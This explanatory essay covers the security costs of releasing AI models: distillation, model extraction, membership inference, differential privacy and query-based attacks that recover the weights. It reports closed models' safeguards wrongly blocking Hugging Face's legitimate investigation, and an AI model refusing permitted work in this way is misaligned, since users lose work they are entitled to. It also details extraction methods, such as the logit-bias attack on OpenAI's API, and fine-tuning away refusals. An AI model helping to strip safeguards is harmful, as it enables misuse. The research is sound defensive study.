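# The security limits of releasing AI models: recreation by others, loss of control, and what queries reveal

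## Releasing a model and what can be lost

Releasing an AI model means giving people outside the organisation that built it some way of using it. The developer may keep the model on its own machines and sell answers over the internet, or it may publish the model as a file that anyone can copy. Either way, the developer loses some security. How much it loses depends on what outsiders receive, which in turn depends on what a model consists of.

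### How a model is made and how it answers

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength, called a weight. To produce the weights, a developer needs data, a method (the network's design, the sequence of training steps and the code) and a great deal of computing power.

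The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean text from across the internet. They then run the network on billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful ones. Those refusals are also stored in the weights, which matters once somebody else holds the file of weights. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre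 at Georgetown University, estimated that the resulting file is several terabytes (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

A query is whatever a user sends to the finished model. The network processes the query's tokens and produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

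p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum taken over all possible tokens *j*.

If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many recent models write a reasoning trace, their step-by-step working, before the final answer. A developer can return only the final text or include the probabilities and the trace, and each addition gives more information to anyone studying the model from outside.

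### The degrees of release

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) placed systems from 2018 to 2022 on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Five steps on this scale cover most current practice.

| Who gets what | What the developer can still do | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Watch all use, change the model, shut it down | Whatever the developer announces, which may be nothing |
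| Selected partners, through a hosted service | Vet users, log queries, refuse requests, update the model, cut off a partner | Partners see answers; the public sees what they report |
| Everyone, through an API | Log queries, filter and refuse, limit volume, ban accounts, update or retire the model | Answers, plus any probabilities or traces that the developer includes |
| Everyone, as downloadable weights | Publish a new version or stop offering the old one | The weights and every internal calculation |
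| Everyone, as weights with data and training code | The same as for weights alone | Also what went into the model and how to build it again |

Giving partners access to a model is less secure than it looks, because the developer cannot fully monitor whether partners share logins or pass files on. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered it as a hosted model. Limited access often precedes wider release, as when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in steps in 2019.

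An API is the interface through which software sends queries to a hosted model. The policy researcher Toby Shevlane coined the term "structured access" for this kind of arrangement. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic could find this out partly because the models run on a system it oversees. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. The developer's control also affects honest customers. When Anthropic retired two models from its API in 2026, every application built on them had to "migrate or break", in the words of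 *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. An API does not hide everything about a model, however. Solaiman notes that outsiders used a public testing tool to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API.

Developers lose most of this control once a model's weights can be downloaded. Websites that host models can remove a file, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still find a copy if someone has stored or reposted it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that withdrawing a download can still slow the model's spread. The developer of an open-weight model can release a fix but can't make users install it, whereas the host of a closed model can apply a fix for every user at once. Licences may forbid certain uses, though Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond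 the Binary*, judge them hard to enforce.

Users gain the control that the developer gives up, and they often have good reasons to want it. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. In July 2026, more than 70 companies urged US policymakers not to prohibit open-weight releases. Developers can also change their positions on releasing weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese company, known for publishing its weights, has now set conditions on future releases, including restrictions on opening weights.

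Few developers release as much as the last row describes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, asks for. A Swiss public consortium did publish the weights, data and code for a national model. Özcan and colleagues observe that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without the data and code. Users can still run and alter it with the weights alone, so releasing the weights is the decisive step for control over how the model is used. The data and code matter mainly to people who want to build another model.

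### Three losses

Recreation means training a model of comparable ability without the original weights. It can happen even if the developer releases nothing, because other people can gather data, buy chips and arrive at similar methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that as methods improved between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the same result takes an eighth of the computing power after two years. Methods are also easy to pass on, and some of the most valuable are short enough to explain in conversation. However, they are of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry them out.

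Offering a model through a public service gives other developers a shortcut to building a similar one. They can use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one, though the student had already been through its expensive early training. After US companies accused Chinese developers of distilling their models, Toner told senators at a hearing that the technique cannot "steal" a model wholesale, but lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of its own training. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep pace.

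A developer can lose control over how a model is used even if nobody builds a rival to it, and this loss is greatest when the weights are open. API users can sometimes word a request to get past the safeguards, but the developer has a chance to notice and respond. Someone who has downloaded the weights can alter them slightly, by fine-tuning on a private machine, so that the model stops refusing requests. The developer cannot see the queries and has no account to close.

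An attacker with only API access can use queries to learn facts that the developer meant to keep private, either about the model or about the people and documents behind its training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term model extraction for attempts to learn a model's design or weights by submitting queries; parameter extraction is the part of this that recovers actual weights. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In training-data extraction, an attacker gets the model to reproduce passages from its training data. Developers can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but these measures don't restrict anyone who has downloaded the weights, and NIST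 cautions that motivated attackers with resources can get around them.

The three losses call for different remedies. Shutting down an API stops further leakage and distillation through it, but doesn't stop rivals from training on other data. Keeping the weights private lets the developer keep control over how the model is used, but others can still study its answers. Someone could also break in and steal the weights file, though this would not be a consequence of release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

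### Copying the weights and copying the behaviour

"Copying" a model can mean several things, some much harder than others. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between them. The strictest is an exact copy, with the same design and identical weights. For many common networks, no one can make an exact copy from the model's answers alone, because different weights can produce identical behaviour.

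Queries can at most identify the family of networks that behave alike, because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, a unit might multiply its input *x* by a weight *w*, add a number *b*, replace any negative result with zero and multiply what is left by an outgoing weight *v*. Its output is v · max(0, wx + b). Multiplying *w* and *b* by ten and dividing *v* by ten leaves the output unchanged for every input. With *w* = 2, *b* = 1 and *v* = 3, an input of 4 gives 27, and it also gives 27 with *w* = 20, *b* = 10 and *v* = 0.3. Reordering the units also leaves the network's output unchanged.

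A member of that family is a functionally equivalent copy, meaning it gives the same output as the original for every input. Looser copies match the original only in some respects. Fidelity measures how often the copy agrees with the original on a chosen range of inputs, including where the original is wrong. Task accuracy measures how often the copy is right. If the original answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, a copy that repeats all its answers has 100 per cent fidelity and 90 per cent accuracy. A copy that gets 95 right is more accurate but has lower fidelity, because it must disagree with the original on at least five questions.

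Jagielski and colleagues distinguish between copying a model to get its ability without paying to develop it, which they call theft, and copying it to practice attacks on the original, which they call reconnaissance. An accurate copy is enough for theft, but reconnaissance requires one that reproduces the original's weak points.

High fidelity is hard to reach even with unusual advantages. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had all the training data and the training settings, yet the replica agreed with the original at most 93.4 per cent of the time. Training involves chance, such as which examples the algorithm draws at each step, so the same data and settings can produce different models. These measures come from work on classifiers, which assign inputs to categories. When people say one company has "copied" another's language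 model, they usually mean something closer to task accuracy, with the two models getting similar scores on similar tests. That is a serious commercial loss, but it does not give anyone else the original weights.

### Who might try

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable state institutions. An operation in the top class may have the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND designed the classes for theft, but the losses that follow from release depend on an actor's mix of data, computing power, skill and patience. States, rival companies and individuals differ in which of these they have as well as in how much.

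A state can wait for results, fund a project that will never make a profit, build on access it has developed over decades, and intercept communications under legal cover. It may lack good training data or the people who know how to use it, but public money can buy much of what is missing. The Swiss consortium, for example, trained its model on public supercomputers.

A rival company is usually better placed to recreate a model soon. It already has engineers, chips and a working training process, so it can immediately use a few thousand good answers or one overheard technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that, in general, the value of a stolen method depends on what the recipient can already do. Commercial pressure makes the company less willing to wait, because a copy that arrives two years late may be worthless.

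Individuals can rarely train a leading model from scratch, but they hardly need to when the weights are downloadable, because the developer has already paid for the data and computing power. Fine-tuning can take only hours on a single high-end chip, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. The largest models still exceed what a home computer can run, so individuals must rent machines or use a smaller model. An individual with an account and some persistence may also be able to extract information by querying a model, at least with the cheaper attacks.

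### What kinds of evidence there are

Evidence about these losses comes from four sources. Theorists study what any attacker could learn under stated assumptions, even with unlimited queries. A proof can permanently rule something out, such as making an exact copy from answers alone, but a theorem about the hardest conceivable network may have little relevance to a network that a company sells. Assessing that network requires experiments. Researchers who have the true weights or the training data can check how much an attack recovered, what it cost and whether a defence stopped it. However, they often test models smaller than commercial ones, on budgets smaller than a state's.

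Case histories can show whether others built a comparable model after a developer announced or released one, and how long it took. They seldom show why, because published methods, cheaper computing and distillation may all have helped at once. Observing deployed systems can show what people attempt against a live service or do with a downloaded file, but only when somebody notices. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of detected attacks will understate what capable states do.

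## What theory says unlimited queries can reveal

For a few simple models, it is possible to work out exactly how many queries an outsider needs to recover every weight. One of them is logistic regression, which researchers in medicine and the social sciences use to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The model multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant β, and converts the total into a probability:

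p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + β)))

### Solving for the weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that anyone can undo the last step with the formula ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns the probability back into the total. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the weights and β. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient, provided none is redundant.

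Suppose a model has two inputs, with hidden values w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and β = 0.5. An outsider can find all three values with three queries.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the outsider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5, so w₂ = −1 |

Any three points would do as long as they don't lie on one line. The logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues tried took 41 queries to copy on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries depends only on the number of inputs, so a model trained on a million records takes no more queries to copy than one with the same number of inputs trained on a thousand.

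The same approach is less exact on a small neural network because the equations are not linear. The attacker has to search for weights that fit the model's answers, and the search can end with weights that are close but not exact. For a network with 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96 per cent of test inputs.

A service can make the attack harder by returning only a label, "yes" or "no". Each answer then shows only which side of a boundary the input falls on, so the attacker has to search for the boundary. *Privacy*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Ozer and Yun, 2026), works through the simplest case, in which a line through the centre of a circle separates the two labels. The attacker tests the midpoint of the arc that must contain the boundary, keeps the half that contains it, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the line's angle to about a thousandth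 of a half-turn, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An attacker limited to random points would need on the order of a thousand for the same precision, since few would land near the line.

The search needs more queries when the model has more inputs. Using only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average for the logistic regressions that had taken 41 with probabilities. Doubling all the weights and β doesn't move the boundary, so the attacker learns from labels how the model classifies every input but not how confident it is. Rounding the probabilities gave little protection. In tests on models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack, and even with two or three places the attack did far better than with labels alone.

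### Networks with hidden layers

Larger networks pass their inputs through hidden layers of units before producing an answer. Much of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the units described earlier that replace negative results with zero. A ReLU's weakness is that its output has a sharp bend.

The earlier unit *v* · max(0, *wx* + *b*), with *w* = 2, *b* = 1 and *v* = 3, outputs zero while *x* is below −0.5, then climbs with a slope of 6. By trying different values of *x*, an outsider can locate the bend, which gives the ratio of *b* to *w*, and measure the change in slope, which gives the product of *w* and *v*. The outsider cannot determine the size of *w* on its own, because doubling *w* and *b* while halving *v* leaves the output unchanged.

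In a full network, the attacker changes the input step by step along a straight line and watches for changes in the output's slope. Each change marks a point where one unit switches on or off. The attacker measures the slope in every input direction just before and just after the switch, then subtracts one set of measurements from the other. The other units contribute the same amount to both, so the subtraction cancels them and leaves the weights of the unit that switched, up to a common factor.

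The sign of that factor is harder to find. A unit with w = −2, b = −1 and v = 3 has the same bend at −0.5 but is active on the left instead of the right. The two units would be easy to tell apart on their own, but in a network the other units add their own slopes, and the bend looks the same in both cases. Unlike a wrong scale, a wrong sign produces a different function. Jagielski and colleagues found the signs by choosing inputs that make every hidden unit except one output zero, which is possible when a network has a single hidden layer with fewer units than inputs. With about 1.2 million queries, they recovered a network of 100,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. The copy gave the same answer as the original on 9,998 of 10,000 test images.

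Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the method to deeper networks by treating the weights like the secret key of a cipher. They recover the first layer, calculate its effect on any input, and use that to attack the next layer. On a network with one hidden layer and 100,000 weights, about three million queries and less than an hour of computing produced a copy whose output was off by at most about 0.00000003. Deeper layers were harder because the attackers generally had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and the number of combinations doubles with each unit. They extracted networks with at most three hidden layers and no more than a few tens of units in each layer after the first.

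Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues avoided that search in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023). They nudged the input in a direction that strongly affects one chosen unit and barely affects the rest. The nudge reaches the output through that unit only if the unit is on. Comparing each nudge with its opposite at about 200 inputs was enough to determine a sign. For a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1.2 million weights, they found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. Trying every combination would have taken 2²⁵⁶ attempts per layer.

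That experiment recovered only the signs of the weights and took their sizes as already known, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep*. In practice, the existing method for finding the sizes stopped working after about the third layer, partly because it treated bends from deeper layers as bends in the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues fixed several of these faults and recovered almost all the weights of eight-layer networks from queries alone. Those networks had only eight units per layer, and the copies were accurate to within 0.036 per cent on 73 per cent of the input space.

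All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's design, can submit any numbers as input, and receives the complete output computed to 64-bit precision. Researchers have begun to relax some of these assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need to know the design. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents an attack on services that return only labels, a restriction that earlier researchers had considered a defence. According to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), the number of queries in that attack grows moderately with the size of the network, but the computing time grows exponentially. Other researchers have since proposed a faster version, but *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes whether it is as fast as they believe.

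A commercial chatbot falls far short of these conditions. Its users send tokens from a fixed list, not arbitrary numbers. Commercial models also tend to use lower precision, and *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the attacks don't apply to the larger 16-bit image networks it studies. Many language models use smooth units, which have no sharp bends. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) measures how the output curves instead, but it assumes the attacker can feed numbers directly into one internal block and read that block's output, and an API allows neither. Researchers have recovered a production language model's last layer through its API, but not the layers beneath it.

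Even under ideal conditions, queries cannot detect some changes to a network. Besides rescaling and reordering units, Canales-Martínez and colleagues list others, such as merging two identical units or deleting one whose output the next layer ignores. The mathematician Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that for networks with a certain smooth type of unit, complete knowledge of the outputs determines the design and every weight, apart from trivial changes of this kind. An attacker would also need a practical way to calculate the weights from the outputs, which his theorem does not provide.

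### Why noise on the answers averages away

A service could add random noise to its probabilities. If it draws new noise for each answer, an attacker can send the same query many times and average the answers. Some answers are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel, and the typical error of the average is the size of the noise divided by the square root of the number of answers. Noise of 0.1 falls to 0.01 after 100 answers and to 0.001 after 10,000. Each extra decimal place requires a hundred times as many queries, which may deter an attacker with a small budget but doesn't limit the precision that unlimited queries can reach.

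The service could store its first noisy answer to each query and return it every time, but an attacker can then vary the queries. Ozer and Yun give an example in which the model holds a secret string of ones and zeros. A user picks some positions in the string, and the model reports whether the number of ones there is odd or even, but gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. To learn the seventh digit, the attacker asks about a random set of positions, then asks again with position seven added, or removed if it was already there. If both answers are correct, they differ exactly when the seventh digit is a one. One pair of queries gives the right digit 82 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over 25 pairs is wrong less than once in a thousand. Storing the answers doesn't prevent this, because every pair uses a new random set.

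Being able to choose the queries makes the problem much easier. Someone who sees only the answers to random sets of positions has to solve a problem called learning parity with noise, and the best known algorithms for it take time nearly exponential in the length of the string.

Averaging works because the errors are independent. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that removes this independence for people who use many accounts. Generative models use random numbers to choose their outputs. Ordinarily, a distiller with *K* accounts that each send *T* queries collects *KT* independent samples, and the bound on the student's error from limited data shrinks as 1/√(*KT*). In the simplest version of the defence, which has no prompts, every account's first output uses the same random numbers, every account's second output uses another shared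 set, and so on. All the accounts then receive identical outputs, so the bound shrinks only as 1/√*T*. With 100 accounts, it is ten times larger than it would be without the defence. A customer with one account still gets outputs with the usual distribution. A distiller who is prepared to wait can get them the same way, so the defence delays distillation but doesn't limit what unlimited queries can teach.

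### A limit on what anyone can learn about the training data

Recovering a model's parameters sometimes also exposes its training data. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on kernel logistic regression, a type of model that keeps some of its training records and compares each new input with them. They built one around 20 images of handwritten digits, solved 50,000 equations for its 1,490 unknowns, and recovered recognisable likenesses of training images. Most models don't store training records this directly, but their weights still depend on those records.

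Differential privacy puts a limit on that dependence. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is zero, including or leaving out one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A small positive δ allows rare results to exceed this factor. Developers usually meet the condition by limiting how much any one record can change the weights at each training step and adding random noise to the step.

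The inequality limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker starts with odds of 1 to 1 that a patient's record was in the training data. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, training with the record was at most *e*, or about 2.72, times as likely to produce the model as training without it. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 2.72/3.72, or about 73 per cent. An attacker who starts at a probability of one in a thousand can reach only about 2.7 in a thousand. These limits hold even if the attacker already knows every other record in the dataset.

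They also hold for any number of queries. Under the post-processing rule, a calculation that uses the result of a differentially private procedure, without going back to the data, has the same guarantee as the procedure. This is because any set of answers that might lead an attacker to conclude the record was present would come from some set of possible weights, and the inequality already covers every such set. Unlimited queries to the model therefore reveal no more about a record than the weights do, and the developer could publish the weights without weakening the guarantee.

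The noise that protects the data went into the weights once, during training. Every answer depends on that same noise, so asking again doesn't average it out. If the service instead protected the data by adding fresh noise to each answer, the privacy losses would add up. With an ε of 0.01 per answer, the simplest accounting would put the total at 1 after 100 answers. Losses also add up when a developer trains a second model on the same records. The post-processing rule no longer applies if the service looks up the original records while answering.

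The guarantee covers one record at a time, which is a serious limitation for text collected from the internet. If a passage appears five times and ε is 1, removing all five copies can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. An attacker who starts with even odds could become more than 99 per cent certain. The guarantee is also weaker for people who wrote many documents in the dataset. Removing duplicates helps, but a developer first has to recognise them, including copies with small changes.

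The definition also leaves the choice of ε open. If an attacker starts out 50 per cent sure that a record was in the training data, an ε of 0.1 limits that confidence to about 52 per cent. The limit rises to 95 per cent at 3 and 99.97 per cent at 8, which is almost no limit. These are worst cases, and measured membership inference may fall well short of them, but a developer who advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has promised very little. A smaller ε generally requires more noise or a tighter cap, and both reduce accuracy. If ε and δ are both zero, the model can't learn anything from the data.

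A strong privacy guarantee for the training data does not keep the model secret. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately useless training procedure that ignores the data and sets every weight of a logistic regression to zero. The procedure is perfectly private because no record affects the result. But the model answers 0.5 to every query, and since ln(0.5 / 0.5) is zero, d + 1 queries reveal all the weights. The researchers suggest that a developer might instead apply differential privacy to the weights, so that answers would not distinguish between models with slightly different weights, but they leave open how this would work. An obvious difficulty is that customers pay for answers because those answers depend on the weights, whereas a good model can do without any single training record.

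### Functions that resist queries

Jagielski and colleagues nevertheless describe small networks that are very hard to copy because they output zero almost everywhere. With 3k units, such a network can output something else for only one input in p^k, where *p* is the number of values each component of the input can take. For images with 256 levels of brightness and k = 10, that is about one input in 10²⁴, and in the worst case an attacker has to find it by trial and error. No efficient method can therefore make perfect copies of every network. This wouldn't reassure a company worried about useful copies, because a copy that always returned zero would match the original on nearly every input.

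Cryptography provides examples of networks that cannot be efficiently copied from their answers, even roughly. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to produce outputs that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) explains how to build such functions into ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, six layers are enough. Anyone who could efficiently learn all networks of that depth from their answers could predict the function's outputs, which would break the cryptography. A single hidden layer gives no such protection, since Ozer and Yun report that a later algorithm can efficiently learn any such network.

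The successful attacks on deeper networks don't contradict these proofs, because the attacks aren't guaranteed to work on every network. They depend on finding the point where each unit switches, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that they can fail when a unit almost never switches. It is still unknown whether the networks that companies train have anything in common with the ones that cryptographers construct. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be surprising if trained networks were secure by accident, because developers design them for accuracy and cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen queries.

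Some theory supports that view for language models. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) covers models whose logits, arranged in a large table, have approximately low rank, meaning that combinations of a few rows nearly reproduce all the others. It gives an algorithm that provably learns such a model from logit queries. The attacker gets a model that behaves similarly, but not the original weights.

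An attacker may also be unable to confirm that a copy is perfect. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks agree on every input is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of weights, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

If most useful models can be learned from queries, a developer might still try to detect clients who are learning them. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) studies defences that look at the pattern of a client's queries and decide whether to cut the client off. Karchmer calls a defence complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops everyone who is trying to reverse-engineer the model. Some models may be hard to learn from queries that resemble honest use, and for those a complete and sound defence would give provable security.

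Karchmer proves that, for models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent, no efficient defence of this type can be sound and also satisfy even a basic form of completeness. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, the secret-string problem above, is sufficiently hard. It constructs attackers who choose all their queries in advance and get past any such defence. The theorem covers only defences that watch queries, not those that limit the number of queries or alter the answers. A monitoring system without proven guarantees may still catch people who make no effort to hide.

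## Experiments that copy a model through its answers

The attacks that recover whole small networks don't work on commercial language models, but researchers have tried other ways to copy these models. Some tried to recover the weights and got one layer. Others trained a second model on the original's answers, and the copy may be able to do much of what the original can.

### Measuring a model's width from outside

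A language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, and the length of this list is the model's width. The final layer is a table of weights with one row for each possible token. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the hidden vector by the matching weight in the token's row and adds up the results. The number of possible tokens is usually much larger than the width. The open-weight model LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32,000 possible tokens and a width of 4,096.

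Carlini, Paleka and colleagues exploited this difference in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A toy model with five tokens and a width of two shows how.

| Token | Weights in the final layer | Logit for prompt 1, hidden vector (2, 1) | Logit for prompt 2, hidden vector (1, 3) | Logit for prompt 3, hidden vector (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
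| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| E | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

An outsider who sees only the logits has three lists of five numbers. Every number in the third list is twice the corresponding number in the first minus the corresponding number in the second. For token D, 2 × 3 − (−1) = 7. This happens because each hidden vector has only two numbers, so the vectors can vary in only two independent directions. Once the outsider has two independent lists of logits, every later list must be a combination of them.

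The number of independent lists is called the rank. Let *W* be the final layer, with one row per token and *h* columns, and let *H* contain the hidden vectors for many prompts side by side. The stacked logits are then

Q = W · H,

and the rank of *Q* can't be more than *h*. With at least *h* varied prompts it will almost always equal *h*, so the outsider can find the width by counting independent lists.

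In a real model, rounding errors prevent any list from being an exact combination of the others, so the attacker calculates the singular values of *Q*, which measure how much each additional direction contributes, and looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the drop comes almost exactly at the 2,048th value. Carlini and colleagues tried the method on six open models and came within one of the true width for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768. The method gave 757, and they found that the model uses only 757 directions.

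The outsider can also use the same logits to recover the final layer itself, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. In the toy case, the outsider could take the first two columns of logits as the weights, giving token A the weights (2, 1) instead of (1, 0). If the hidden vectors for the three prompts are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1), these weights reproduce every logit in the table. Carlini and colleagues prove that logits alone can't remove this ambiguity completely. Companies often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, and in principle just one mixing would fit such coarse values, but finding it could be computationally infeasible.

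### Getting the logits through an API

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned complete lists of logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens to steer what the model writes. An attacker could combine the two features to find the logit of any token.

Suppose a token is too unlikely to appear among the top five. The attacker adds 20 to its logit, and the API now returns a log-probability of about 0 for that token and −17 for the token that was originally most likely. The boosted token's logit is now 17 higher than the other's, so before the bias of 20 it was 3 lower. Each query can boost four tokens and use the originally most likely token as a reference point. By repeating this across the vocabulary, the attacker gets every logit for one prompt, apart from a shared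 constant that doesn't affect the probabilities.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the attack on five models that the company was offering in January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found, but withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
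| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found, but withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. For Ada and Babbage, the typical error in the recovered weights was less than 0.001 after allowing for the unknown mixing. In the tests on open models, randomly chosen weights were off by about 0.02.

The researchers chose not to extract the final layers of the GPT-3.5 models, and they deleted the data from the attacks they did carry out. The final layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, about 131 million, or roughly 2 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers, because the network applies non-linear steps between them. Nobody can run a model with only its last layer, and the researchers knew of no immediate practical use for it. The width is more useful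 to a competitor, since it often indicates how large the whole model is.

### After the APIs changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing the log-probabilities alone would not have stopped it, because an attacker who can still set biases can raise a token's bias until the model just starts to output it, and work out the logit from that. The researchers' best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the API also returned the top five log-probabilities.

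The companies removed different features. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), OpenAI's API still offered biases and the most likely token's log-probability in mid-2025. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) lists GPT-5 and Anthropic's models as offering no probabilities as of April 2026, and Google's Gemini as offering the top 20.

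An attacker who can't set biases sees a token's log-probability only when the model produces that token. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, got around this by sampling up to a million continuations of each prompt. They wrote the prompts from unusual sequences of characters, such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, so that no next token would be much more likely than the others. They then kept only the tokens that a large group of prompts had all produced, which gave them a table without gaps to which they could apply the rank argument.

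They tested the method on 32 open-weight models with between 135 million and 30 billion weights. The estimated width was off by 23 per cent on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10 per cent for twelve. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was well below the true width of 4,096, probably because even the largest number of samples they used was too small.

The method typically took about 400 billion tokens per model, and to reach a given accuracy it cost 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 attack. At $1 per million tokens, that would be $400,000 for a rough estimate of one number. Ellis and colleagues also used response times to estimate the number of layers and total weights, with errors of around 50 per cent for models with at least three billion weights. They ran all these tests on their own copies of open models. The width estimate still requires one log-probability per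 token, so it wouldn't work on an API that returns none. Ellis and colleagues also describe an approach that needs only text. It involves asking a model about obscure facts and comparing its score with those of open models of known size, because larger models can memorise more.

### Early imitations of ChatGPT

Distillation requires none of this access to probabilities. The copier needs only a commercial model's answers and an open-weight model to fine-tune on them.

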